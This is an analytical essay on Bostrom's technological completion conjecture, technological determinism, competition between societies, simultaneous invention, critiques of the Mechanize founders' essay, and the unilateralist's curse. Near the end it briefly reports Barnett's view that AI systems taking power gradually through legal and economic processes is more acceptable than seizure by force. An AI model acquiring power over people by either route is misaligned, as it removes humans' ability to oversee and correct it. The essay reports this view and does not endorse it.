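# If every important technology is eventually developed: how order, institutions and chance shape the outcome

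## The claim that every important capability will be attained, and what it leaves open

The technological completion conjecture holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the conjecture and gave it its standard wording in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), which he had circulated as a draft in 2007. He presents it as the bold version of the milder expectation that people will obtain most such capabilities in the long run. He adds that someone might find the underlying idea plausible and still doubt that the conjecture is strictly true.

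The conjecture draws on the idea that the distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose position one hour into a trip is hard to predict, but who will predictably have arrived after five hours. Similarly, it might be hard to predict the path technology takes but fairly easy to predict where it ends up.

Some people infer from this that steering technology is pointless, since everything possible will come anyway. Others infer that the laws of physics have more or less settled what societies will eventually look like. Both inferences need extra premises. To judge those premises, we need to know whether having a capability determines how people use it and, if it doesn't, how much the order of inventions, the institutions around them and luck can change the outcome.

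### What the words cover

Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, to mean all "instrumentally useful culturally-transmissible information". A tractor is an artefact, and the technology is the information that lets people build tractors, so a civilisation can possess a technology without owning a working example. Language, sorting algorithms, double-entry bookkeeping and Robert's Rules of Order, the American manual of procedure for meetings, all count as technologies. The definition blurs the line between technologies and the social framework in which people use them, because rules of procedure are both. That line matters later. Taken literally, the conjecture covers knowledge of how to run institutions that nobody has yet invented, whether or not anyone chooses to run them.

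A basic capability is something a civilisation can do, such as flying or curing a disease, as distinct from any particular device that does it. Bostrom doesn't formally define the term, but his argument depends on this distinction. He allows that if history were re-run, the Industrial Revolution might happen in another place or century, or be replaced by a slow trickle of invention. He even allows that technology could develop along different paths, leading to quite different systems. This is consistent with the conjecture because different systems can provide the same capability. In *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter that discusses the conjecture, Anders Sandberg points out that relays, vacuum tubes and transistors can all do the switching in a computer.

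"Important" is the weakest word in the formula because Bostrom sets no threshold for it. The closest he comes is a list, early in the paper, of matters that are fundamental to the human condition by almost any standard, including whether machine intelligence surpasses biological intelligence and whether life from Earth colonises the galaxy. Without a threshold, a defender of the claim can always dismiss an unattained capability as unimportant, so a fair test would have to specify beforehand which capabilities count as important.

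The phrase "effectively cease" makes the condition easy to meet. Research can slow down, move between countries or stop in a whole field, and the condition still holds as long as research in general continues. The claim also has no deadline. Bostrom asks people who doubt some future technology whether they doubt that it is feasible or only that it will come soon, and suggests they consider 50 years, then 200, then 10,000. The challenge is reasonable, but a claim without a date is very hard to refute, and the absence of some capability in the year 2500 would count only weakly against it.

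The wording has stayed the same in Bostrom's formal writing but is looser elsewhere. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) repeats the 2009 sentence word for word, as quoted in *Differential technological development*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. That essay uses the conjecture's name for the argument that cutting research funding is futile. In the book, Bostrom grants the conjecture for the sake of argument but denies that it makes such cuts futile, because it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context.

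Bostrom's talk from the same year, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), puts the claim less carefully. It refers to "all possible general useful technologies", where the paper refers to capabilities, and states the condition as "unless civilization collapses". The EA Forum wiki entry *Technological completion conjecture* goes further by dropping both "important" and "basic", so it covers every technological capability that physics allows and is much easier to attack.

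### Why the route would not matter in the end

Bostrom compares all the basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide to a box of large but finite volume, and research effort to sand poured into it. Where people pour the sand determines where the piles rise and how fast. If they keep pouring, the whole box fills.

The claim depends on progress in one field spilling over into others. Suppose funders neglect a line of research for a century. Bostrom describes two ways people could still obtain the capability. They might reach it indirectly, through a technology developed for some other purpose. Or general advances in instruments and understanding might make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. In the second case, the project requires less and less effort even while nobody works on it, until a single enthusiast or a small firm can finish it.

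The claim can be put a little more exactly. Take two histories in which research never effectively stops, and write C₁(t) and C₂(t) for the sets of important basic capabilities that people in each have attained by time t. On any given date the two sets may differ a great deal. According to the conjecture, both eventually grow to the same set C*, which contains everything that some possible technology could provide. Physical law and the available materials determine C*, and nothing in its definition refers to history. (The sets count what people have attained at some point. Whether they keep it is another matter, and civilisations do forget things.)

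*What might we infer about optimized futures?*, an essay on futures in which technology approaches its limits, argues that everyday demands could pull a society towards continued development even if no individual wanted the end state. Demand for cheaper food and less pain, for example, could keep development going.

The picture of sand filling a box assumes part of what it is meant to support, because sand slides sideways under its own weight and the box has no sealed compartments. Whether knowledge spreads as freely from funded fields to neglected ones is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies. General-purpose instruments such as microscopes and computers help almost everyone, but work in neighbouring fields helps much less with a capability that needs a huge dedicated facility and shares few parts with anything else.

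### How the conjecture could be false, and how its condition could fail

Bostrom says the conjecture is not true by definition and describes two ways it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that even an indefinitely long effort would never reach it. Or some capability might be well within reach, but nobody ever develops the one technology that provides it, even though research continues in every other field.

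If a project breaks down into feasible steps, people will complete it given enough time, however many steps there are. A real barrier would be something like an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors, that engineers cannot build by trial and error, and whose parts they cannot test separately. Bostrom raises this possibility when discussing whether complexity could stop technological development altogether, which he finds unlikely because it would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence all at once. But if such a barrier blocked even one important capability, it would be false that all of them will be attained, so his argument against a general halt supports the conjecture less than it might seem to.

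The conjecture can also be true and irrelevant, because its condition fails. Research might effectively cease through extinction, through collapse or through stagnation.

Extinction is the simplest case. Bostrom collects some estimates from the literature up to 2007. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30 per cent, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave it no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first. Bostrom himself had argued in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent, though that category includes permanent stunting as well as extinction. These figures are all judgements, and he warns that scholars who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it. Even if the true figures are several times lower, the chance that the condition fails is not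 negligible.

Collapse is more likely to delay completion than to prevent it. Bostrom notes that every recorded collapse has been local and that other societies carried on. He finds it hard to think of a plausible global collapse that humans survive but that makes rebuilding permanently impossible. If people do rebuild, research resumes, so the exception in the 2014 talk, "unless civilization collapses", is too broad. To prevent completion, collapse would have to recur forever, each time before civilisation got much further than the last. Let pₙ be the chance that the n-th cycle ends this pattern, through either sustained growth or extinction. The chance that the pattern survives N cycles is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N), which shrinks to zero as N grows unless the pₙ fall towards zero fast enough. With a constant 1 per cent chance per cycle, the probability that the pattern survives 500 cycles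 is about 0.7 per cent.

That leaves stagnation, where technology levels off and stays there. The most discussed cause is a decision to stop. According to Bostrom, this would require enough reluctance to overcome the current momentum of research, and enforcement that stops every country and underground movement from continuing. The halt would have to last tens of thousands of years and come about without tools, such as worldwide mind control, that would transform the human condition. These conditions are demanding, but he concedes that a plateau is more likely to last than a cycle of collapses. A very stable regime with strong surveillance and control of its population might prefer things as they are.

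The conjecture assumes that research continues, so it would not apply if the world stopped all research. It would be false if the world permanently prevented even one important capability while other research continued.

### Sandberg's objection, and what his reply changes

Sandberg paraphrases the conjecture as the claim that if something can be done, somebody will eventually do it. He supports it with a few old visions that came true. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew, and helicopters arrived centuries later. Charles Babbage conceived a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and by 1991 most of it existed. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote about genetic engineering for human health in 1923, and doctors now perform gene therapy.

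Such a list is weak evidence, because anyone compiling it picks ideas that worked. The Babbage case is still a useful example of Bostrom's indirect route. Electronic computers had been calculating for decades by the time somebody built his machine, so people had the capability long before they had the device.

Sandberg then raises an objection of his own. Intelligent life can reach only finite resources, because the universe is expanding, and probably has only finite time, because protons are likely to decay. But the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of components. A machine made of a row of 100 parts, each of which can be any of ten kinds, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible designs, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So there must be quite simple machines that nobody will ever build, and strictly speaking, people cannot do everything that is doable.

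He calls this complaint uninteresting, and he is right if it is aimed at Bostrom's wording, since almost all of those 10¹⁰⁰ machines do nothing useful and the useful ones mostly duplicate each other's functions. The complaint does refute the wiki version, or at least any reading of it that counts each odd function of each odd machine as a separate capability.

In his positive reply, Sandberg says what matters is whether an advanced civilisation could attain a significant capability it still lacked if somebody needed or wanted it. That somebody can be an individual or a small group, and he observes that achieving technological ends has generally become easier and more widespread over time.

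The reply is sensible, but it changes the claim more than Sandberg acknowledges. Bostrom conjectures that people will obtain the capabilities, whereas in Sandberg's version they will only be able to. A capability that a mature civilisation could easily develop but that nobody ever wants would be a counterexample to Bostrom's wording, the second of his two ways for the conjecture to be false, but not to Sandberg's. Sandberg's version is therefore safer, but what actually gets developed then depends a good deal on what people want. His version could hold even if some terrible weapon never existed because nobody ever wished for it. But a single dissenter may be enough to bring the weapon about, which is why Sandberg finds the conjecture worrying.

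He also describes the conjecture as, in a sense, a denial of path dependence, the dependence of a later state on the course of earlier events. On this view, earlier events affect which technologies exist at first, but the differences eventually disappear. He points out that most research on path dependence in technology covers fairly short stretches of history, whereas the conjecture is about the total span. A well-documented case in which an inferior design lasted eighty years is therefore only weak evidence against it. For the same reason, the conjecture doesn't help predict the next eighty years. It also denies path dependence only in capabilities, and leaves open whether the way people live depends on the path taken.

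Sandberg thinks people have good reason to act together to try to prevent the conjecture from coming true, because some possible technologies might be able to end the world. He is pessimistic about the prospects, but the proposal makes sense only if the conjecture is an empirical claim that human decisions could falsify.

### What a mature civilisation could probably do

Writers on the long-term future use "technological maturity" for the state in which a civilisation has attained nearly all the capabilities technology could give it. In his 2014 talk, Bostrom treats the present human condition as a metastable region, where a civilisation can remain for some time but which it will probably leave eventually, either by going extinct or by reaching technological maturity.

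Lists of what such a civilisation could do regularly include control of ageing. Bostrom calculates that somebody who kept the mortality rate of a 20-year-old, a risk of death of roughly one in a thousand each year, would live about a thousand years on average. The lists also include machine intelligence beyond the human level, perhaps including the emulation of individual human brains on computers, and molecular nanotechnology, which is manufacture with control over the placement of molecules. The last item is usually settlement of space, which Bostrom imagines in the talk as a bubble expanding at a significant fraction of the speed of light until it takes in all the resources that cosmic expansion leaves within reach.

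To explain how anyone could know this in advance, Bostrom relies on what the engineer Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science. Its practitioners use computer simulation and derivation from established physical laws to study physical systems that nobody can yet build. They may also study how one could get from present tools to the tools that would make such a system. For example, an engineer can work out that a structure would be stable and strong long before any factory could produce it.

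The method supports a conclusion about whether a capability is possible. The conjecture adds that people will attain it if it is also important and research continues. Each step in this argument can fail. Bostrom admits that the method will not always give a definitive yes or no, and he notes that a considerable amount of such work on molecular nanotechnology had produced no consensus on whether it was feasible. The method can also miss capabilities that are possible. *What might we infer about optimized futures?* considers the objection that there may be hidden potential far beyond what current physics seems to allow. Lists of mature capabilities are best read as a sample, with some wrong entries and probably many missing ones.

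### Three claims that people run together

If the conjecture and its condition are both true, Bostrom says, the results may still depend on the order in which people develop technologies, the "social, legal, and cultural frameworks" in which they deploy them, the choices of individuals and institutions, and other factors, including chance. Obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it in a particular way, "or even that it will be used at all". He thinks these influences are often hard to predict, and harder to predict than which capabilities people will eventually obtain. He avoids the word "progress" because he does not assume that more capability makes life better.

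In the 2014 talk, Bostrom makes a narrower statement, that given completion "all our choice really concerns is the sequence" in which people confront dangerous technologies. He says this partway through a chain of arguments meant to show how conclusions can flip back and forth, so it is weak evidence of his considered view. Taken at face value, it would mean that people have no choice over frameworks or use, which the conjecture does not justify.

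Giving three claims separate names clears up much of the confusion. Completion is the claim that people eventually attain all the important capabilities. Fixed sequence is the claim that the capabilities arrive in one order, whatever anyone does. Fixed use is the claim that once the capabilities have arrived, they determine how people live. Completion implies neither of the others, because people could attain the same capabilities in different orders and use them in different ways.

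The claim that every important capability will eventually be attained has no deadline, so no observation will settle it, but some evidence bears on it. Feasibility studies help to show what is possible. The record of capabilities that societies have refused or banned is more informative, especially whether the refusals held while the rest of science advanced.

The order in which technologies develop is partly fixed because some need others first. Sandberg gives the examples of telescopes, which need clear glass, and the telegraph, which needs electricity. Many other technologies develop slowly and independently of each other, and he regards their order as highly contingent. The evidence for how contingent the order is includes how often separate inventors reach the same result at about the same time, and how long workable ideas go unused. Formal models can then show when a change of order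 would matter.

The best evidence on fixed use comes from societies that had the same technology under different institutions, and from capabilities that people had but did not use. Experiments run several times from the same starting conditions show how much chance can affect a group, and historical cases suggest where it may have done so. Because differences between societies might fade, studies of whether they persist over centuries also matter. Bostrom accepts that deployment has varied widely between times and places. This variation refutes a crude version of fixed use, but not the version in which societies eventually converge.

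The order in which technologies arrive, and how they are used, can also affect whether the rest are ever developed. An early weapon might cause human extinction, or an early surveillance system might permanently halt progress. In either case, research would stop before the remaining capabilities were attained. Different histories therefore end with the same set of capabilities only if they avoid such outcomes.

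If the histories that reach completion all end with the same capabilities, any lasting differences between them must come from the order in which those capabilities arrived, from institutions, from choices or from luck. Anyone who expects no lasting differences has to suppose that some force, usually taken to be competition, pushes every society to use its capabilities in the same way.

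## Arguments that competition decides how technology is used

Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate about technological determinism to that remark. Writers use the term both for the claim that technology develops largely independently of human choice and for the claim that it largely determines what societies become.

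Modern defenders of both claims usually appeal to competition. They argue that a society which refuses a useful machine will lose ground to one that accepts it, so no society can refuse in the long run.

### What machines require of the people who run them

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) asked why technologies arrive in the order they do and how a technology affects social relations. He thought productive technology advances along a single path. A society has to master the hand-mill before it can build steam-mills, and it can't develop nuclear power without electricity. As evidence, he pointed out that inventors often invent the same thing at about the same time and that inventions are seldom far ahead of existing technology. He also thought many scientists would be willing to predict, in general terms, what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead.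 He knew of no empirical studies of the question and claimed only to have shown that the idea was plausible.

His explanation is stronger than his evidence. To build a steam engine, people need to know something about how steam behaves, but they also need to be able to cast large iron cylinders accurately. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam-driven device in antiquity, but nobody could build an industry on it until metalworkers could make the parts. Even in the eighteenth century, James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit a piston to its cylinder. Other industries also have to change to suit a new machine, and that takes capital, which societies accumulate slowly.

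Heilbroner argued that each kind of machinery needs a certain workforce and a certain kind of supervision. Medieval craftsmen could work at home and keep varied hours. Workers in a steam-powered factory had to come to the machine and keep to its timetable, and more intricate production needed more managers. But the Soviet Union, he noted, had much the same machinery as the capitalist countries without their capitalists. He thought Marx would have been closer to the truth had he written of the "industrial manager" rather than the capitalist. He couldn't tell whether computers would bring a new kind of capitalist or a commissar, but he was sure they would bring technicians and bureaucrats.

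The political theorist Langdon Winner made a similar argument in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). His clearest example is the atomic bomb, which he argued is so lethal that any state that owns one has to keep it under a centralised and rigid chain of command. His claim applies to the organisation that handles the bomb, not to the rest of the state. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept strict control over their warheads for decades, although they had very different governments.

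Both arguments therefore support a limited version of fixed use, in which a technology determines how people organise the work of running it but leaves much of the surrounding society undetermined. Heilbroner called his position "soft determinism", a phrase he took from the philosopher William James, and thought it applied mainly to the market economies that grew up after 1700. Firms in these economies adopted machines because of costs and prices, and governments had few means of controlling the results, so technical change seemed to happen by itself. He expected this to last until the public gained far more control over technology. Surprisingly for a determinist account, this makes the power of machines over society depend on institutions.

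### How people settled on one kind of bicycle

Sociologists attacked determinism from another direction. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, borrowed a rule from the sociology of science that people's acceptance of true and false beliefs should be explained in the same way. A sociologist who follows it can't explain belief in X-rays by saying that X-rays exist, while blaming social pressure for belief in N-rays, a supposed form of radiation that physicists later rejected. Applied to machines, the rule means that a historian can't explain a design's success simply by saying it worked better, because people may have disagreed about what working better meant.

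Pinch and Bijker's main example is the bicycle. According to *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, many different machines had an equal claim to the name in the late nineteenth century, and the puzzle is how one of them became "the bicycle" while people abandoned the others. Pinch and Bijker call the early openness "interpretative flexibility". A high front wheel could look exciting to one rider and dangerous to another. They call the process that ends the disagreement "closure", and they look for its causes in the social groups involved. *The Social Construction*, a set of university lecture notes on the case, lists engineers, male and female riders, and people who objected to cycling altogether. Many people thought it improper for women to ride the high-wheeled machines. Lawson's bicyclette, an early low-wheeled model, sold badly even though the modern design grew out of it.

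The bicycle case is good evidence that technical merit alone doesn't determine which design wins, at least not quickly. It is weaker evidence against the view that capabilities determine use, because cyclists almost everywhere ended up riding roughly the same machine. The debate was also about what form the bicycle should take, not whether people could travel on two wheels.

*The Social Construction of Technology* makes a different criticism, drawing on organisational sociology and political economy to add the structural influences that such studies tend to leave out. The groups that argue over a design have unequal power, and they don't choose in isolation. A manufacturer who backs a design that few people want may go bankrupt, whatever the design means to him.

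### How competition could select uses

The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed in 2015 that determinists and constructivists can both be right, at different scales. A historian who follows one design for twenty years will see people arguing, bargaining and changing their minds. Someone who compares many societies over many centuries will mostly see the arrangements that survived. Dafoe called his explanation "military-economic adaptationism", meaning that military and economic competition confines societies and their technologies to certain paths. The argument goes roughly as follows:

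1. Societies differ in which technologies they use and how they organise themselves around them.

2. They compete for territory, trade, allies and people.

3. Some of these arrangements make a society richer or stronger than its rivals.

4. Societies with those arrangements grow faster, or conquer others.

5. The rest copy them, or shrink until they no longer matter much.

Competition can produce an outcome that nobody wants. Every ruler might prefer a world without some weapon and still buy it, because a neighbour might. Dafoe treats military and economic competition as a special case of a broader theory, in which many kinds of pressure select among ways of combining technology and social life. The broader theory can also include the constructivists' cases, where the pressure is fashion or moral disapproval.

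The strength of this selection depends on the difference in growth rates. Suppose two societies start out equal and one adopts a technology that raises its growth from 2 to 3 per cent a year. After t years it is (1.03/1.02)ᵗ times as large as its rival, or about 2.65 times as large after a century. That is a big difference between two military powers. But the slower society has also grown to more than seven times its original size, and growing more slowly does not by itself make it disappear. For that to happen, the larger society has to use its size to invade, coerce or take over markets.

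Selection through growth alone can also be slow. If the adopters begin with 1 per cent of the world economy and grow at 3 per cent a year while everyone else grows at 2, they will take about 470 years to reach half of it. If they grow at 7 per cent, they will take about 96. If a society gives up a tenth of a percentage point, growing at 2.9 instead of 3 per cent, its rival will get only about 10 per cent ahead in a century. Many societies could accept that for the sake of something they cared about. A technology that raises output once but leaves growth unchanged exerts even less pressure, because the gap never widens.

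Copying can work much faster than growth. Milner and Solstad point out in *Technological Change and the International System* that states get most of their technology from abroad. They argue that leaders push adoption harder when international competition is more intense, because they fear attack or coercion, and conclude that such competition is an important incentive for technological change. This supports the step in the argument where rivals copy one another. It also means that the pressure varies, so a period with less rivalry should leave governments more room to refuse a technology. But adopting a technology is only part of using it, and two states might both build railways out of fear of each other and then run them under quite different laws.

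### When the mechanism fails

Competition constrains how a society uses technology only if rivals can harm it. An isolated society can go without a useful technology for a very long time, and so could a world government or a society that had defeated all its rivals. This is a problem for the view that competition determines the final outcome. If competition ends with one winner, the winner can use its capabilities however it likes, and the long-run result would depend heavily on who won and what they wanted.

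The advantage also has to be large compared with the next best option, because refusing a technology does little harm when there is a close substitute. It has to arrive soon enough as well, since a ruler who fears invasion next year won't care much about a benefit that takes eighty years.

Agreements can remove competitive pressure, provided the parties can detect and punish cheating. If every rival gives up the same weapon, none of them falls behind. A promise that nobody can check is much less useful, because each side has to consider what happens if the other secretly breaks it.

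For competition to determine how a technology is used, one use must also outperform the others. If several ways of organising a factory are about equally productive, competition will eliminate less productive methods but won't select among these. A rival country can copy the factory and keep its own courts, religion and welfare system, unless those also affect output.

The argument is strongest when past events don't affect which option is most competitive. Production often gets cheaper as firms gain experience, so a design may become cheaper than its rivals because it sold first. Competition would then favour the early leader, and a different order of arrival could produce a different winner. Strong competition increases this effect because it gives firms less time to develop an alternative that isn't yet profitable.

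### The claim that the future is already fixed

In October 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, published a much stronger form of determinism. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that people will end up with "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", and by much the same means, whatever they choose now. It compares humanity to a stream that reaches the bottom of a valley whatever barriers people put in its way. The essay ends by inviting readers to apply for engineering jobs at the company, so the founders benefit if engineers believe the argument, though this doesn't make it wrong.

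Proponents of this view start from the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions. They then give cases in which separate inventors or civilisations arrived at the same thing. Finally, they list controls that failed. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but couldn't stop Protestantism from growing. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within about five years.

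Barnett and colleagues explain apparent counterexamples by the size of the advantage a technology gives. Governments could restrict nuclear power, they argue, because coal, oil and gas do the same job, but nuclear weapons had no substitute, so many countries built them. They admit that human cloning looks like a real exception, but reply that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge and has been feasible for only about one generation.

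The distinction between technologies with and without substitutes is sensible, and it matches one of the conditions for military-economic adaptationism. The list of failures is less convincing because it was hand-picked. China kept knowledge of silk-making from spreading west for centuries, although foreigners would have made a fortune from it. A fair test would need a list of attempted controls compiled by someone who didn't know how they ended.

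Barnett and colleagues also concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate how others use it. This concession weakens their argument more than they acknowledge. If a government holds one technology back for thirty years and leaves another alone, it can reverse the order in which they are invented, even if it doesn't change what people eventually invent. Delay is compatible with the technological completion conjecture, which has no deadline, but it is a serious problem for the claim that the order is fixed.

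Dependencies between inventions fix the order only within a chain. There are 252 ways to interleave two separate chains of five inventions each. Costs and demand would make many of these orders unlikely in practice, but the dependencies alone don't rule out any of them.

The authors argue that artificial intelligence able to replace workers entirely will outcompete tools that assist them. In their example, a better vacuum cleaner still needs a person to operate it, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with no human workers. They infer that machines will eventually replace workers in nearly all jobs. This is a good reason to expect firms to want such machines. To establish that competition leads to a single social outcome, the authors would also have to show that it settles who owns the machines, what governments tax and how people without wages live.

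### What simultaneous invention shows

Heilbroner and the founders of Mechanize both base their arguments on simultaneous invention, which does occur. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to smelt aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing an electric current through it. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for almost identical telephones.

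In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected many cases of independent multiple discovery and asked whether inventions are inevitable. Robert Merton went further in 1961. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, he called these discoveries "in principle the dominant pattern" in science and treated discoveries made only once as the exceptions that need explaining.

Simultaneous invention is strong evidence about the arrival of technologies. If Hall had died young, the world would still have had cheap aluminium at about the same time. When two people reach the same result a year apart, removing the first would probably delay it by only about a year. Heilbroner admitted that the idea of simultaneity is impressionistic, and a historian who describes inventions loosely enough will find more matches. But the descriptions would have to be very loose to explain away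 cases as close as aluminium and the telephone.

Multiple discovery is much weaker evidence about order. Suppose that over some period each available discovery attracts an average of two independent discoverers, and that the numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent chance events. Then 59 per cent of the discoveries will have two or more discoverers, 27 per cent will have one, and 14 per cent will have none. Among the discoveries that people make, multiples outnumber single ones by more than two to one, much as Merton would expect. Yet people still miss about one in seven of the available discoveries, and which ones they miss is a matter of chance. Somebody will probably make those discoveries later, so the model supports the completion conjecture, but the order could still vary considerably.

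Independent inventors also tend to share the same surroundings. Hall and Héroult didn't know of each other's work, but they could draw on the same chemistry and hope to sell to similar industries. Because they reached the same result separately, we know it didn't depend on one person. Testing whether it depended on nineteenth-century scientific institutions and markets would require a world in which those were different.

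Barnett and colleagues compare the Aztecs and the Spanish, whose civilisations had been separate for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519. Both had irrigation, cities on a grid, currency, monarchs, tax officials and professional armies. These similarities are better evidence of independent development than two chemists making the same discovery in the same year. But the list leaves out important differences. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but not on carts, and the Spanish had ocean-going ships and steel weapons. Disease and local allies contributed greatly to the Spanish conquest, but these differences mattered too, so two societies with roughly similar technology can still differ in ways that decide which of them rules the other.

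Another problem is how to decide when an invention became possible. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. They take this as a sign that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites are in place. Computing power is a reasonable prerequisite to choose here, but if one can pick the last missing prerequisite in hindsight, almost any invention will seem to have come promptly.

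Simultaneous invention shows very little about how a technology will be used, and one of Heilbroner's own cases is evidence that use depends on local conditions. The French introduced a system of interchangeable parts, and the English later introduced one independently, but it did not catch on in either country for lack of government interest or demand. It succeeded in the United States, which had government support, expensive labour and no tradition of craft guilds.

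### Which premises the critics reject

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects the premise that each problem has only one efficient solution. He agrees that technologies depend on earlier ones, but argues that people at a given level of development can choose what to work on next. For example, they can work on defensive computer security without waiting for new methods of attack. Barnett and colleagues supported their view with the example of vertebrates and octopus-like animals, which separately evolved eyes that look remarkably alike. Drago replies that spiders do well with eight eyes. Evolution finds some solutions repeatedly, but it also maintains many different ones at the same time.

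One of his examples supports the other side. He observes that people in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never invented the state, and explains that they didn't face the kind of competition that produces states. This counts against the idea that every society must develop a bureaucracy at a certain stage, but it fits well with military-economic adaptationism, which predicts convergence only where there is enough competition.

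Drago also accuses the founders of Mechanize of changing their claim. They first say that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, but later restrict this to technologies that offer a quick and overwhelming advantage. A determinist can then dismiss any technology that people could have developed but didn't by saying that its advantage must have been too small. Bostrom's word "important" creates the same difficulty for the completion conjecture. The objection is fair, but determinists could answer it by specifying in advance how large an advantage has to be and how soon it has to arrive, and then checking whether any society ever turned down such an advantage.

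He argues that people have deliberately changed the order of inventions before. He cites solar and wind power, which governments subsidised before either could compete, and the American Moon programme, which created an early market for integrated circuits. These are good examples of changing the timing, but it is harder to say whether they changed anything in the long run, because someone would presumably have developed cheap circuits eventually.

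Drago wants AI developers to speed up work on tools that make people more productive, before full automation arrives. He thinks the incentive to build such tools is greatest while ordinary people still have money to spend, and that larger sales would make the tools cheaper and better. If he is right, whether assistance or automation is more competitive depends partly on which comes first. Drago has a commercial interest in the idea because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is working on AI models aligned to individual users. His proposal depends heavily on how long assisted workers could keep up with machines that need no assistance, and he doesn't estimate this.

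He adds that people who really believed automation was inevitable wouldn't need to recruit anyone to bring it about. This point is weaker, because Barnett and colleagues say that people can still choose whether to hasten automation, so recruiting people doesn't contradict their view.

Other critics dispute the idea that histories converge. One argues that a few people and moments have enormous influence, such as the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, and that many such accidents together make technological histories diverge. The claim about influence is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because small accidents can change the path a history takes without changing where it ends up. Histories stay different only if something prevents competition from making them converge again. A nuclear war could do this by killing the people who would have continued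 the research.

Another objection is that Barnett and colleagues treat humanity's poor ability to coordinate as permanent. People have built larger and more capable institutions over time, and a civilisation that could make binding agreements would have much more choice about technology. This challenges what is probably the argument's most important condition, that rivals can't reach enforceable agreements. However, better coordination might take centuries to develop, while the technologies people hope to control could arrive within decades.

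*Water Above the Ocean* accepts a good deal of determinism. It says that growing rice, which needs shared irrigation, produces different societies from growing wheat, and that societies which farmed with ploughs became more patriarchal than those that used hoes. But it argues that the route still matters even when the destination is predictable. Water runs downhill, yet there are lakes and glaciers far above the sea, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Similarly, the Amish still live without much modern technology. They can do so partly because the country they live in protects them from invasion, so they are a better example of what happens without military competition than of a society resisting it.

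The same reply compares how countries left the British Empire. Its author thinks Britain would have lost them all eventually. But Canada and Australia withdrew slowly and peacefully, while Indian independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands, and India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. The comparison can't isolate the effect of how each country left, because these countries differed in many other ways. It does show that someone could know they all became independent and still know little about what happened to the people living there.

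*Water Above the Ocean* also uses determinism to argue against the Mechanize founders' optimism. If governments treat citizens well partly because they need their labour, automation would remove one reason to do so. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett himself estimated the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Mechanize argued in a later post, which Drago also quotes, that most people would still live well because governments already redistribute income on a large scale. That may be true, but the good result would then depend on taxation and welfare.

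In an online discussion of the essay, Barnett said he objects to AI systems seizing power by force but has far fewer objections to people handing it over gradually through legal and economic processes. He hopes his work will help bring about a gradual handover. So he, too, thinks the same capability could lead to very different outcomes and that what people do now can affect which one occurs.

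## Arguments that rules matter most when one actor can do harm alone

Competition pushes societies towards whatever works for their most successful rivals. But some capabilities let one actor cause harm alone, almost regardless of what most people do. One laboratory can make a dangerous method public even if nine others keep it secret. The same capability can therefore be fairly safe or almost certain to cause harm, depending on how many people have it and what rules bind them.

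### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of many independent actors can carry out a harmful act, it tends to happen too often, because only one of them needs to misjudge it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, and showed that it arises even when everybody means well. In their example, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one overestimates the benefits and goes ahead, and the world cools by almost a degree.

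Suppose an act is harmful, and each of n actors has a probability p of wrongly judging it worthwhile. If their errors are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 5 per cent, P is 5 per cent for one actor, 40 per cent for ten and 92 per cent for fifty. The capability and each actor's judgement are the same in all three cases.

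As n grows, P approaches 1. Something close to fixed use is therefore true of capabilities of this kind. If enough people can use them alone and nothing stops them, somebody will. But a modest rule can greatly change the result. If two of the ten actors have to agree before anyone goes ahead, the chance of the harmful act falls from 40 per cent to about 9 per cent. Over ten such decisions, the chance of at least one harmful act is still 59 per cent with the rule, compared with more than 99 per cent without it.

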